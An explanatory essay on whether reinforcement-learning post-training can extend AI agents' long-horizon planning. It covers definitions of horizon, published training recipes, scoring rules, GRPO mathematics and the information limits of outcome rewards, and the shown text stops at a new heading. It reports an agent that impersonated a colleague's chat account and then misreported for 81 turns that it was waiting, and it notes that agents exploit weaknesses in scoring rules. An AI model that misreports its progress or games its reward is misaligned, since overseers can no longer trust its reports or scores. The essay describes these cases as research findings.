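# Whether general post-training can keep improving AI agency and long-horizon planning

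## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which it learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used post-training to produce agents, which are language models that take actions with tools, see the results, and continue until they meet a goal or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and extra computing power at the time of use. Researchers disagree about how far post-training can improve agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, which takes planning, noticing errors, revising the plan and staying on the task.

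### An agent at work

Suppose a company's invoicing program prints the wrong due date on invoices issued on 29 February, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent lists the program's files and reads a dozen of them. At step 14 it writes a short test that reproduces the bug, and at step 20 it changes two lines in the function that calculates due dates. The new test passes, but four older ones now fail because the code that charges late fees relied on the wrong dates. The agent undoes its change, reads the late-fee code, and then changes both the due-date function and the late-fee code. At step 50 every test passes and the agent stops.

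The model itself produces only text. The harness is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the loop that Wolfe describes in *Agentic RL*, the model writes some text, which may contain a command for a tool. The harness runs the command, adds the output to what the model can read, and checks whether to stop, for example because the agent has reached a step limit, the tests pass, or the model has declared the work finished. On a long job, the harness may also replace the early steps with a summary so that the record still fits into the amount of text the model can read at once. The agent works inside an environment, which is a real or simulated setting with tools and a scoring rule. Here the environment is a private copy of the company's files, a command line and the tests. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first instruction to the score.

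Pretraining had already given the model its knowledge of programming languages, calendars and invoices, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But nothing in that stage rewarded finishing a job. Post-training often begins with imitation, in this case of recordings of successful repairs. It then moves to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A developer might run the February repair sixteen times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and score an attempt 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If three attempts score 1, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make what happened in those attempts more likely. It then moves on to the next of many thousands of tasks.

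Much of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for language models scored single responses, for instance by whether people preferred them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between that setting and an agent's task. In the older setting the horizon is $T = 1$, so the episode ends after the model reads a prompt and gives one response. An agent's task has $T > 1$. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, but the agent sees only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the probability of each possible next state depends on both the current state and the action, $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. In the invoice repair, the late-fee code was part of the state from the beginning, but the agent observed it only after its first repair had broken something.

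### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

People call a task long-horizon when it takes many steps, when it would take a person a long time, or when its outcome isn't known for a long time. These properties often occur together, but a task can have one without the others.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. It separates this from long context, which is how much text a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to another. With a harness that summarises well, a model can work through a task of many steps in a short context. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), tasks with many steps are hard because the model must keep making coherent progress when each step depends on earlier ones, even though the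 individual steps may all be easy.

A step count can overstate how long a task's horizon is, because a struggling agent takes more steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and notes that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In one run it describes, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions it took over 22 minutes, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

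Human working time avoids that problem because it measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how demanding the work is, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish in ten minutes what takes an engineer a day, or it might run for a very long time on undemanding work. Wang and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) while the decisions stay simple.

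A long time horizon also doesn't amount to the ability to replace a person. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. Kwa, who works at METR, the organisation that made the measure prominent, says there is no right answer because none of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a human. A claim that an AI "handles projects of months" therefore needs to specify how much supervision it has and what kind of workplace it is in.

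The wait for a result matters most for training. *Tev* (2026) says long tasks provide little training signal because the reward arrives only on completion. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that gets nearly everything right and fails at the last step can receive the same score as one that fails at the start. In the invoice repair the wait is short, because the tests run in seconds. Choosing which of two drugs to take into a clinical trial is a single decision that takes perhaps a few weeks, but the result may be years away. A difficult proof can take a mathematician months, but a proof-checking program can confirm it almost at once. Progress on proofs and program repairs, even very long ones, is therefore weak evidence about work like the drug choice, where the result comes long after the decision.

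### The claim in three strengths

"General" post-training means methods that aren't designed for one domain. The same procedure of attempting tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model can be used for repairing programs, filling in spreadsheets or searching the web, though each may need its own environments. A rule for valuing chess positions, by contrast, would be domain-specific. The stronger versions of the claim go beyond the weakest by adding that a general method also produces a generally capable agent, which is a separate question.

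The weakest version of the claim is that post-training improves an agent on the tasks it trains on and on similar ones, so an agent trained on enough program repairs gets better at repairing programs. Sceptics mostly accept this. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that current methods will not lead to human-level AI, but still expects RL to make language models reliable tools in some fixed environments. Even this limited result could matter a great deal economically if developers found it worthwhile to build environments for one valuable task after another, though the cost of building them would limit how far it could go.

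A stronger version of the claim adds transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or environments outside the training set. Practice at program repair would teach general habits, such as checking a result before building on it, going back when a plan fails, and keeping track of what remains to do. An agent with those habits should also do better at reconciling accounts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended this view in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that the company builds its RL environments "because we want to generalize", and drew a parallel with pretraining. GPT-1, an early language model trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly, but GPT-2, trained on a wide range of internet text, began to cope with tasks it had never seen. Amodei expects RL to generalise better too as its training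 tasks broaden from mathematics competitions to code and then to much else.

An agent's skill may transfer to new domains but not to longer tasks, or the reverse. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected skill to transfer to longer tasks. He thought a large amount of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones would be enough.

The strongest version of the claim is that such improvement can continue steadily until agents handle projects that take months. Amodei describes performance on RL tasks as log-linear in the length of training, so each equal step up in performance requires multiplying the training by some factor. Steady progress over time may therefore require steeply growing amounts of training. It may also depend on new ideas. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argues that the straight trend lines in AI progress are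 the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that a shortage of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown. The strong claim is therefore compatible with changes in training methods, as long as the new methods are still general post-training.

Some supporters of the strong claim think later increases in task length will be easier than earlier ones. In *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo reports an intuition that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks is inherently harder than going from one-year to ten-year tasks. That would make sense if someone who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a ten-year project. But this is still an intuition, and it has little bearing on the range from hours to months, which the strong claim has to cover.

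### The opposing claim

Skeptics think long projects require a different kind of ability, which more of the same training will not provide, though they differ on what that ability is. They can hold this view and still accept every gain that post-training has produced.

For Ruthenis, it is staying on-target across long inferential distances, when the problem has moved far from anything the model learned in training. The invoice repair needed common programming knowledge and a few facts about one program. Six months into replacing the company's whole billing system, the work would depend on hundreds of facts that exist nowhere else, such as why the team abandoned one database, which customer has a special contract, and which temporary shortcut everything now relies on. An agent that is very good at combining familiar patterns might succeed at the repair but fail at the replacement. If so, further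 training would let the agent handle longer tasks with familiar patterns, but would not remove the limit.

Patel thinks the missing ability is instead learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that there is little point in training models in advance to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel answers that the way a particular lab prepares its slides matters, that the next small task in the same lab would need another training pipeline, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build these pipelines for them. Patel grants that teaching common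 tools once, in advance, makes sense, and expects human-level learning on the job to arrive eventually, perhaps after another five to ten years of progress.

Amodei's partial reply is that a trained model can already learn and adapt within a long context, of a million tokens for instance, so some of what Patel asks for may happen without any change to the weights. How much of a job fits into such a context is an empirical question. The two objections need separate tests because an agent that kept excellent notes might stay on course for months without any lasting change to the model. That would answer Ruthenis's objection. Patel would still be right about how the model learns, but the job would not require the kind of learning he says is missing.

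### Telling the two apart

A rising benchmark score fits both views if the benchmark resembles the training tasks. The views differ on how gains should change as tasks become less like those used in training. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and environments, explains the basic test in an account of its own training work. The gap between the improvement on similar tasks not used in training and the improvement on outside benchmarks indicates how much of the gain is specialisation. This comparison is sound, although Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result.

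The comparison also has to separate the effect of training from other causes of improvement. A better harness or more inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) can raise a score with no change to the model. Chen and colleagues list working out how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the harness among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

Commenters on *A Bear Case* proposed tougher tests, in which models would play new games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelance platforms, or enrol at a remote university and graduate. A METR researcher replied that the first two would be well worth measuring but the third would be much harder, since a degree takes people years. Every direct test of the strong claim has the same problem, because it requires waiting for agents to attempt projects that last months. The alternative is to look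 for indirect evidence on which the two sides would make different predictions.

| What to observe | Favours the claim | Favours the opposing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Domains for which nobody built training environments | Gains keep pace with those on trained tasks | Gains shrink quickly with distance from the training set |
| Tasks longer than those in training | Agents trained mostly on short tasks finish them | Each extension needs training at the new length, at steeply rising cost |
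| Work that depends more and more on facts found along the way | Agents notice wrong turns and recover | Agents lose the thread, even where each step is easy |
| Several weeks in one unfamiliar workplace | The agent improves with experience, or does well without it | The agent stays a newcomer until someone trains it for that workplace |
| Work with slow or disputed results | Gains appear there too | Gains stay with tasks that a program can score |
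| A newer model with the old harness and the same inference compute | Most of the improvement remains | Most of the improvement disappears |

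## How a language model is trained to act over many steps

Developers who have published their methods for training agents mostly combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as in the invoice example. They differ in how they choose tasks, score attempts, run and learn from episodes, manage context during long episodes, and test the trained agent.

### Tasks and environments

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, treats a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. In the invoice repair, the tests are the verification system. Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) the company had agents build them. One agent takes a public code repository, or a recorded session in which a model did badly, and checks that the program runs in an isolated container. It then designs a change to the program and two sets of tests.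 One set should fail before the change and pass afterwards, and the other should pass both before and after. A second agent installs the software and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspecting agent reads their attempts to find errors in the task, such as tests that don't match its description. A repair agent fixes these errors, and the task goes through inspection again.

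DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for this model, so its results provide little evidence of how much a better algorithm would have added. The company attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of its tasks and environments, which suggests that a standard method keeps working when a developer can supply better tasks.

The number of training tasks can be small. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on 72 tasks, made up of three variants each of 24 scenarios. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps such as email, payments and music. A typical task is to pay back two friends after finding out from their text messages how much the user owes them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement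 Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans a trip within a budget and other constraints by calling six search tools. For a model with 3 billion weights, going from 100 training queries to 1,000 raised the success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%, but adding another 1,000 of the same kind raised it only to 50.8%.

The difficulty of the training queries mattered more. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 hard queries, which combined demands about transport, meals and accommodation, it succeeded on only 25.9% of the test. It reached 45.3% when trained on easy queries alone and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of difficulties. A model learns most from tasks that it sometimes solves, and some developers deliberately select such tasks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did this for Agents-A1, an agent described in *Scaling the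 Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026). The team had a model try each of its web-search questions five times and kept about 2,000 that the model answered correctly on some attempts but not all.

Developers also choose how much to vary an environment's surface details, because a model that always sees the same tool names may come to depend on them. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence therefore randomised the names of tools, the names of their settings and the wording of the instructions. All attempts at the same task used the same version, so their scores stayed comparable.

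### The scoring rule

The simplest rule is an outcome reward, a score given only for the final result of an episode. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which trains agents for scientific discovery, an episode earns 1 if a verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The AppWorld reward also comes only at the end, but it is the fraction of tests passed, so a partly successful attempt can earn partial credit. Some tests check that the agent changed nothing it should have left alone.

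Programs can't easily check whether a report or a slide deck is good, so for this kind of office work the K2-Horizon team had a language model grade the finished files against a list of criteria. This lets developers train agents on many more tasks, but the scores are less reliable. Agents learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever scoring rule a developer gives them.

Wu and colleagues compared four scoring rules on TravelPlanner while holding everything else constant. One gave credit for every satisfied constraint, one only for satisfying whole categories of constraints, and one only for a completely correct plan. The last began with detailed credit and moved to all-or-nothing scoring during training. This gradual rule worked best for their two smaller models, while detailed credit worked best for the largest, with 7 billion weights. They conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient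 for long episodes, but their results support a weaker conclusion, because all-or-nothing scoring came within one to three points of the best rule at every size. With the 3-billion-weight model, for instance, it raised success from 12.2% after imitation to 46.6%, against 49.9% for the best rule. However, the study's example episodes averaged only about nine tool calls, and detailed credit may matter more when episodes are longer.

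Developers often add small penalties for bad habits. K2-Horizon's penalties apply to commands that the harness can't parse and calls to tools that don't exist, while Agents-A1's apply to repeated searches. A model that learns to avoid penalties scores higher, which can make its progress on the work itself look larger than it is. During the training of K2-Horizon's office-work model, the score with penalties included rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties. The score for the work itself rose from 69.3% to 80.3%.

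### Imitation before trial and error

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successes, and a model may have none on an unfamiliar task. Before training, the models in the TravelPlanner study succeeded on at most 0.1% of the test. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model attempt 5,000 queries, kept 1,198 successful attempts in the right format, and trained their models to reproduce them. This raised the models' success rates to between 6.9% and 19.7%, depending on model size, and reinforcement learning then raised them to between 34.9% and 62.8% with the best scoring rule for each size. They kept the imitation stage short so that the models would still try varied approaches afterwards.

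Agents-A1 relied far more on imitation. Its first stage used about 100,000 recordings, averaging 45,000 tokens each, of web research, programming, science and general tool use. That stage raised its score on GAIA, a test of assistants that search the web and use tools, from 59.8 to 95.2, and later training added less than a point. But many of the recordings came from stronger models. Copying them can help a developer behind the frontier progress quickly. Since a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, the GAIA result is weak evidence about how much post-training can improve the best agents.

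Imitation can also make a model worse. In the AppWorld study, Chen and colleagues trained the model on recordings made from the benchmark's reference solutions, and its success rate fell from 39.2% to 6.2%. A plausible reason is that polished solutions contain no exploration or recovery from errors, so a model that copies them practices neither. Training the model on its own successful attempts instead raised its success rate to 47.9%, and repeating the process with the improved model raised it to 58.3%. Reinforcement learning reached 71.3% without any imitation stage, which was possible because the original model already solved more than a third of the tasks.

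Some developers now introduce agent recordings much earlier. The K2-Horizon team added them during what it calls mid-training, when the model still learns to predict text but from more carefully chosen material. The largest model then went straight to reinforcement learning, and further imitation came last, to fill gaps such as unfamiliar harness formats. Introducing recordings earlier makes it harder to say how much of an agent's skill comes from post-training, since one developer may use the same recordings in mid-training that another uses in post-training.

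### Running the episodes

For each task, the developer runs a group of attempts from the same starting point. With a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer tasks in each batch. K2-Horizon's office-work training used 64 tasks with 32 attempts each, while its tool-use training used 16 tasks with 128 attempts. Published episodes mostly last tens of turns. A turn is one output from the model, usually followed by a reply from the environment. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which generates environments with hidden rules for an agent to work out, has some of the longer episodes. It allows up to 1,000 turns, but half its episodes end within 31.

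| Training run | Tasks | Attempts per task | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Chen and colleagues | 72 | 6 | Up to 40 turns |
| TravelPlanner, Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | 8 | Up to 30,000 tokens |
| Agents-A1, web search | About 2,000 | 8 | Up to 300 tool calls |
| *K2-Horizon*, office work | 5,600 | 32 | 20 turns on average at the start of training, 14 at the end |
| *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 2,200 | 16 | Median 31 turns, limit 1,000 |

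The 50-step invoice repair would be a fairly long episode by these standards. Projects that take months are far outside this range, so the strong claim holds only if training episodes become much longer or skill learned in short episodes carries over to long projects.

Every attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment that keeps the agent from damaging anything outside it. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, reports running tens of thousands at once in the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek reports needing millions at once. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a post on the blog codepointer, the Chinese developer Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train its Kimi K3 model. Many sandboxes hold copies of the same task, so these figures are not counts of different tasks.

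Attempts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive chips idle. The K2-Horizon team therefore updated the model while attempts were still running. An unfinished attempt paused, kept its sandbox, and continued with the new weights. The team dropped any attempt containing text from a model more than five updates old. The drawback is that the model learns partly from the behaviour of its earlier versions. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of small models playing simple games, found that training worked better with fresh attempts after every update than with one batch reused for five or ten updates.

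Sandboxes also crash, and counting every crash as a failed attempt would penalize the model for faults it didn't cause. If a sandbox failed for technical reasons, the K2-Horizon team discarded the whole group of attempts. Crashes are more common in long episodes, so keeping only the attempts that didn't crash would have biased the comparison. DeepSeek counts a crash as a failure when the agent caused it. When Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random during training, failure rates of up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the agent learned more slowly and did clearly worse on a test with working tools.

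Pretraining used most of the computing power for K2-Horizon. Post-training the largest model took 13.3 days, with 8.6 spent on imitation and 4.7 on reinforcement learning. These figures can't be converted into shares of computing power, because the team trained several specialised models at the same time and counted only the longest chain of runs.

### Updating the model

Most of these projects use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which judges each attempt against the others at the same task. If a group contains $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

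$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the invoice repair eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes the text of the two successful attempts more likely and the text of the six failures less likely. Each success is weighted three times as heavily as each failure.

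If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt is favored over another. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula undefined, so the K2-Horizon team discards such groups. If the model solves a task a quarter of the time, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures about 90% of the time. If it solves the task once in a hundred attempts, that falls to about 8%, and even a group of 128 would include both only about 72% of the time. Developers therefore choose tasks of moderate difficulty and often begin with imitation.

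The advantage then weights every token that the model wrote. In the K2-Horizon version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} \rho_{i,t}\, A_i \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

averaged over tasks. Here $q$ is the task, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. $T_i$ contains only the positions of tokens that the model wrote, so it doesn't learn to imitate the output of its tools. The factor $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for text that an older version of the model produced, and the team caps it at 2. Since $A_i$ is the same throughout an attempt, a wasted step in a successful repair gets as much credit as the step that fixed the bug. Dividing by $|T_i|$ gives long and short attempts equal weight overall, but it also means that each token in a long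 attempt counts for less. *Openhagen Worlds* divides by a fixed number instead, which keeps the weight of a token constant and lets long attempts count for more.

Dividing by the standard deviation is also debatable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of 2.65, but if four succeed, each has an advantage of only 1. The division therefore gives extra weight to attempts at tasks where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues' model scored 71.3% without the division and 61.9% with it. They suggest that the model had more to learn from tasks it could sometimes solve.

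An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an episode will turn out. This can give a smoother signal than comparing attempts, but it takes more memory and the predictions may be poor. On AppWorld, a version with a critic reached only 50.8%. Other variants of GRPO explore more, for instance by branching off new attempts at points where the model is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that branching raised their smallest model's success rate from 30.1% to 37.5%. With their largest model, branching reached 58.3%, compared with 62.8% for plain GRPO, and used about 50% more computing time.

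Although the AppWorld reward measured only results, training changed how the agent worked. Chen and colleagues found that after training, the agent looked up documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed command about a third as often. Words such as "assuming" became roughly thirty times rarer in its reasoning. Before training, for example, the agent assumed that a user's contacts in a payment app were the user's roommates, and sent reminders to the wrong people. After training, it looked the roommates up.

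### When training becomes unstable

In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion weights on games that included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Frozen Lake, in which the player slips at random. Scores rose at first and then often collapsed. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, a failure the researchers call the Echo Trap. In Sokoban, the model's average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates.

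Warning signs appeared before the collapse. In one run on Frozen Lake, the rewards within each group became nearly identical around update 40, but the average reward did not collapse until around update 90. Very large weight updates usually meant that the model would not recover. Wang and colleagues kept training stable for longer by using only the starting positions where results varied most. When they trained with a critic, keeping the most varied half of the starting positions prevented collapse on Frozen Lake, but the same filter helped GRPO only modestly.

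These were tiny models in episodes of at most five turns. The K2-Horizon team also reports that long-horizon training made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a short corrective stage for them. Larger models seem less fragile. Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight agent on AppWorld, then ran it 100 times on one task. It succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of commands.

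### From specialists to one agent

Developers often train a separate specialist model for each kind of work, then combine them. Training Agents-A1 by imitation on all domains at once raised most of its scores but lowered some. Its score on a test of following detailed instructions, for example, fell from 70.2 to 68.7. The team attributed this to conflicts between the working styles that different domains require, so it trained specialist teachers, some by further imitation alone and some with reinforcement learning as well.

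The tool-use teacher's training included a rule to partly address groups in which every attempt failed. A judge checked failed attempts against a list of partial goals, and the team added half of the resulting advantage to the ordinary one. Failures that came close to success therefore ranked above those that made little progress. This stage used only 64 hard tasks, which the team reused many times.

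In the third stage, a single student model attempted tasks from every domain. The teacher for each domain supplied its own probabilities for each next token in the student's attempt, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. This method, on-policy distillation, gives a training signal at every token instead of one score per episode. Instruction following recovered to 80.6, and the score on a test of research-level science rose to 40.0, from 2.5 originally and 31.7 after the first stage.

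Kuaishou also trained five specialists and combined them by distillation. The K2-Horizon team merged the weights of its specialists directly, which takes a few minutes and keeps most of their gains. Each of the three projects used general methods to produce a single agent for many kinds of work. But they built tasks and scoring rules separately for each domain, so the breadth of these agents is not by itself evidence of transfer.

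### Fitting a long episode into view

An episode can grow longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Much of that text is tool output, which made up about 84% of an episode in K2-Horizon's search training. Shortening tool output there saves far more space than shortening the model's own reasoning. When Agents-A1 opens a web page, another model first reduces the page to the information relevant to the query.

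For long jobs in machine-learning engineering, the harness that produced Agents-A1's training examples also replaced earlier steps with a summary. The agent could record decisions and failed strategies in a notebook that remained available after those steps were summarized. It could also hand an analysis to a second agent, which worked in its own context window and returned only a report. Such methods let work continue indefinitely, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters a hundred steps later. A larger context window avoids that loss but needs more memory and computation. DeepSeek extended the window to a million tokens during reinforcement learning and saw further gains on extremely long tasks.

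Developers must also decide how to treat an attempt that reaches its limit before finishing. *RISED* (2026), which trains on shopping, household and database tasks with a limit of 20 turns, gives unfinished episodes a reward of −0.2. This encourages an agent to finish, but may also teach it to hurry. The K2-Horizon and TravelPlanner projects count such attempts in the group's average reward but don't train on their text, which avoids punishing an agent for sound but slow work.

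### Testing on held-out tasks

A fair test needs tasks that differ from the training set in more than their details. AppWorld has three variants of each scenario and keeps all three in the same split. Chen and colleagues used one set of scenarios to choose the best version of their model, then tested it on 168 tasks from 56 other scenarios. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* tests on 300 new environments from the families used in training and 800 from eight unseen families.

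Test information can leak into training less obviously when developers revise environments in response to test results. *EnvOpt* (2026), which redesigns its environments during training, uses one part of each benchmark to guide the changes and keeps another part hidden until the final comparison.

Measuring how much training improved a model requires a reliable starting score as well as a reliable final one. Agents-A1 scored 79.8 on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The model it started from has an official score of 81.2, but scored only 32.5 when the Agents-A1 team tested it. Training added 47 points if the team's result is used as the starting score, but the final score is 1.4 points below the official one.

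## Why long tasks are hard to learn from

As training episodes get longer, successful attempts become rarer, one score has to cover more steps, and each attempt uses more computing power without giving the model much more to learn from.

### Finding a first success

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 80% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is $0.8^n$, which for 20 steps is 1.2%. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. For the 20-step task, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is $1 - (1 - 0.012)^8$, or about 9%. If the task takes only 5 steps, the agent succeeds 33% of the time and 96% of groups contain a success. At 50 steps, the length of the invoice repair, about one attempt in 70,000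 would succeed.

Real agents can do better than this because they recover from some mistakes, as the invoice agent did when it undid its first change. But they may also get each step right less often as tasks grow longer. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Sudoku puzzles in which an agent fills at most one cell per turn. Before any training on the puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved 64% of those with 5 empty cells. At the same accuracy per move, it would have solved about 26% of those with 15 empty cells, but it solved only 10%. Part of the shortfall may be because puzzles with more empty cells have fewer clues.

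A stronger model can start with longer tasks. A model with 27 billion weights solved 28% of the 15-cell puzzles without any training on them. But small gains per step don't make long tasks easy. The agent in the example would have to raise its success rate per step from 80% to about 95% to finish 20 steps as often as it now finishes 5.

### Dividing up one score

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If the invoice repair fails because of a mistake at step 45, training makes the 44 sound steps before it less likely too. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because good steps occur more often in successes than in failures. Longer episodes need more attempts for this to happen. In a simplified form, the estimate that training uses to change the model's weights is

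$$\hat g = (R - b)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_H).$$

Here $R$ is the episode's score, $b$ is the score it is compared with, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each term $g_t$ is the change to the weights that would make the action taken at step $t$ more likely. Zheng and colleagues explain that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to $H$ if no single action affects the score much and the terms are roughly uncorrelated. Learning from 20-step episodes as precisely as from 5-step ones would then take four times as many attempts, each four times as long.

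GRPO's baseline $b$, the group's average score, adds more noise because it estimates the chance of success at the start of an attempt, and that chance changes as the work proceeds. Suppose the invoice agent succeeds 25% of the time overall, and 70% of the time once it has written a test that reproduces the bug. If it then succeeds, the steps after the test should get credit of $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. GRPO gives them $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, before any division by the standard deviation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive how much variance this mismatch adds in *From Outcomes to Actions*. In the example, it adds $(0.7 - 0.25)^2 \approx 0.20$ to an unavoidable variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, nearly doubling it. When they trained agents to search for answers, the mismatch could worsen as they allowed more turns.

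A critic, the second network used in PPO, can revise its prediction at every step, but it learns from the same scarce scores. In the Sudoku experiment, PPO raised the 4-billion-weight model's success rate from 64% to 91% on puzzles with 5 empty cells. On puzzles with 15 empty cells, the critic failed to learn useful predictions and the success rate fell from 10% to zero.

### Information per episode

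*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website, compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after each prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already predict much of this, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 new bits for most of pretraining.

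A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per episode. Ord says the episodes used to train early reasoning models were more than 10,000 tokens long, and guesses that episodes for tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more would be about a million. RL therefore provides less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. At the upper end of that range, pretraining provides roughly a million times as much information for the same amount of compute.

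Even one bit is a best case, because a score that the developer could have predicted carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the score supplies on average

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 only at $p = 0.5$. In the example with 80% success per step, a 5-step episode supplies 0.91 bits and a 20-step episode supplies 0.09. Since the longer episode also has four times as many steps, it supplies about 40 times less information per step.

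Ord accepts that some bits are worth far more than others. Much of what pretraining offers is the exact wording of forgettable text, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a repair worked. The TravelPlanner results support this point. With all-or-nothing scoring, eight attempts at each of 1,000 queries supply at most 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, per pass through the training set. Training on those scores still nearly quadrupled the 3-billion-weight model's success rate. A kilobyte is far too little to teach a model about hotels, budgets and search tools, but it can be enough to select better habits from those the model already has. Ord's estimate is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that RL can teach a model much new knowledge than to doubt that it can improve planning.

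Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects RL on language models to bring fewer unplanned gains in untrained areas than pretraining did. The information estimate alone can't establish this prediction about transfer, because one widely useful habit might take very few bits to teach.

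The essay quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from months-long projects would be slow progress. An agent may finish a month of human work in much less time, which shortens the wait, but it would still have to generate all the tokens for that work before it received a score.

### Changing only the length

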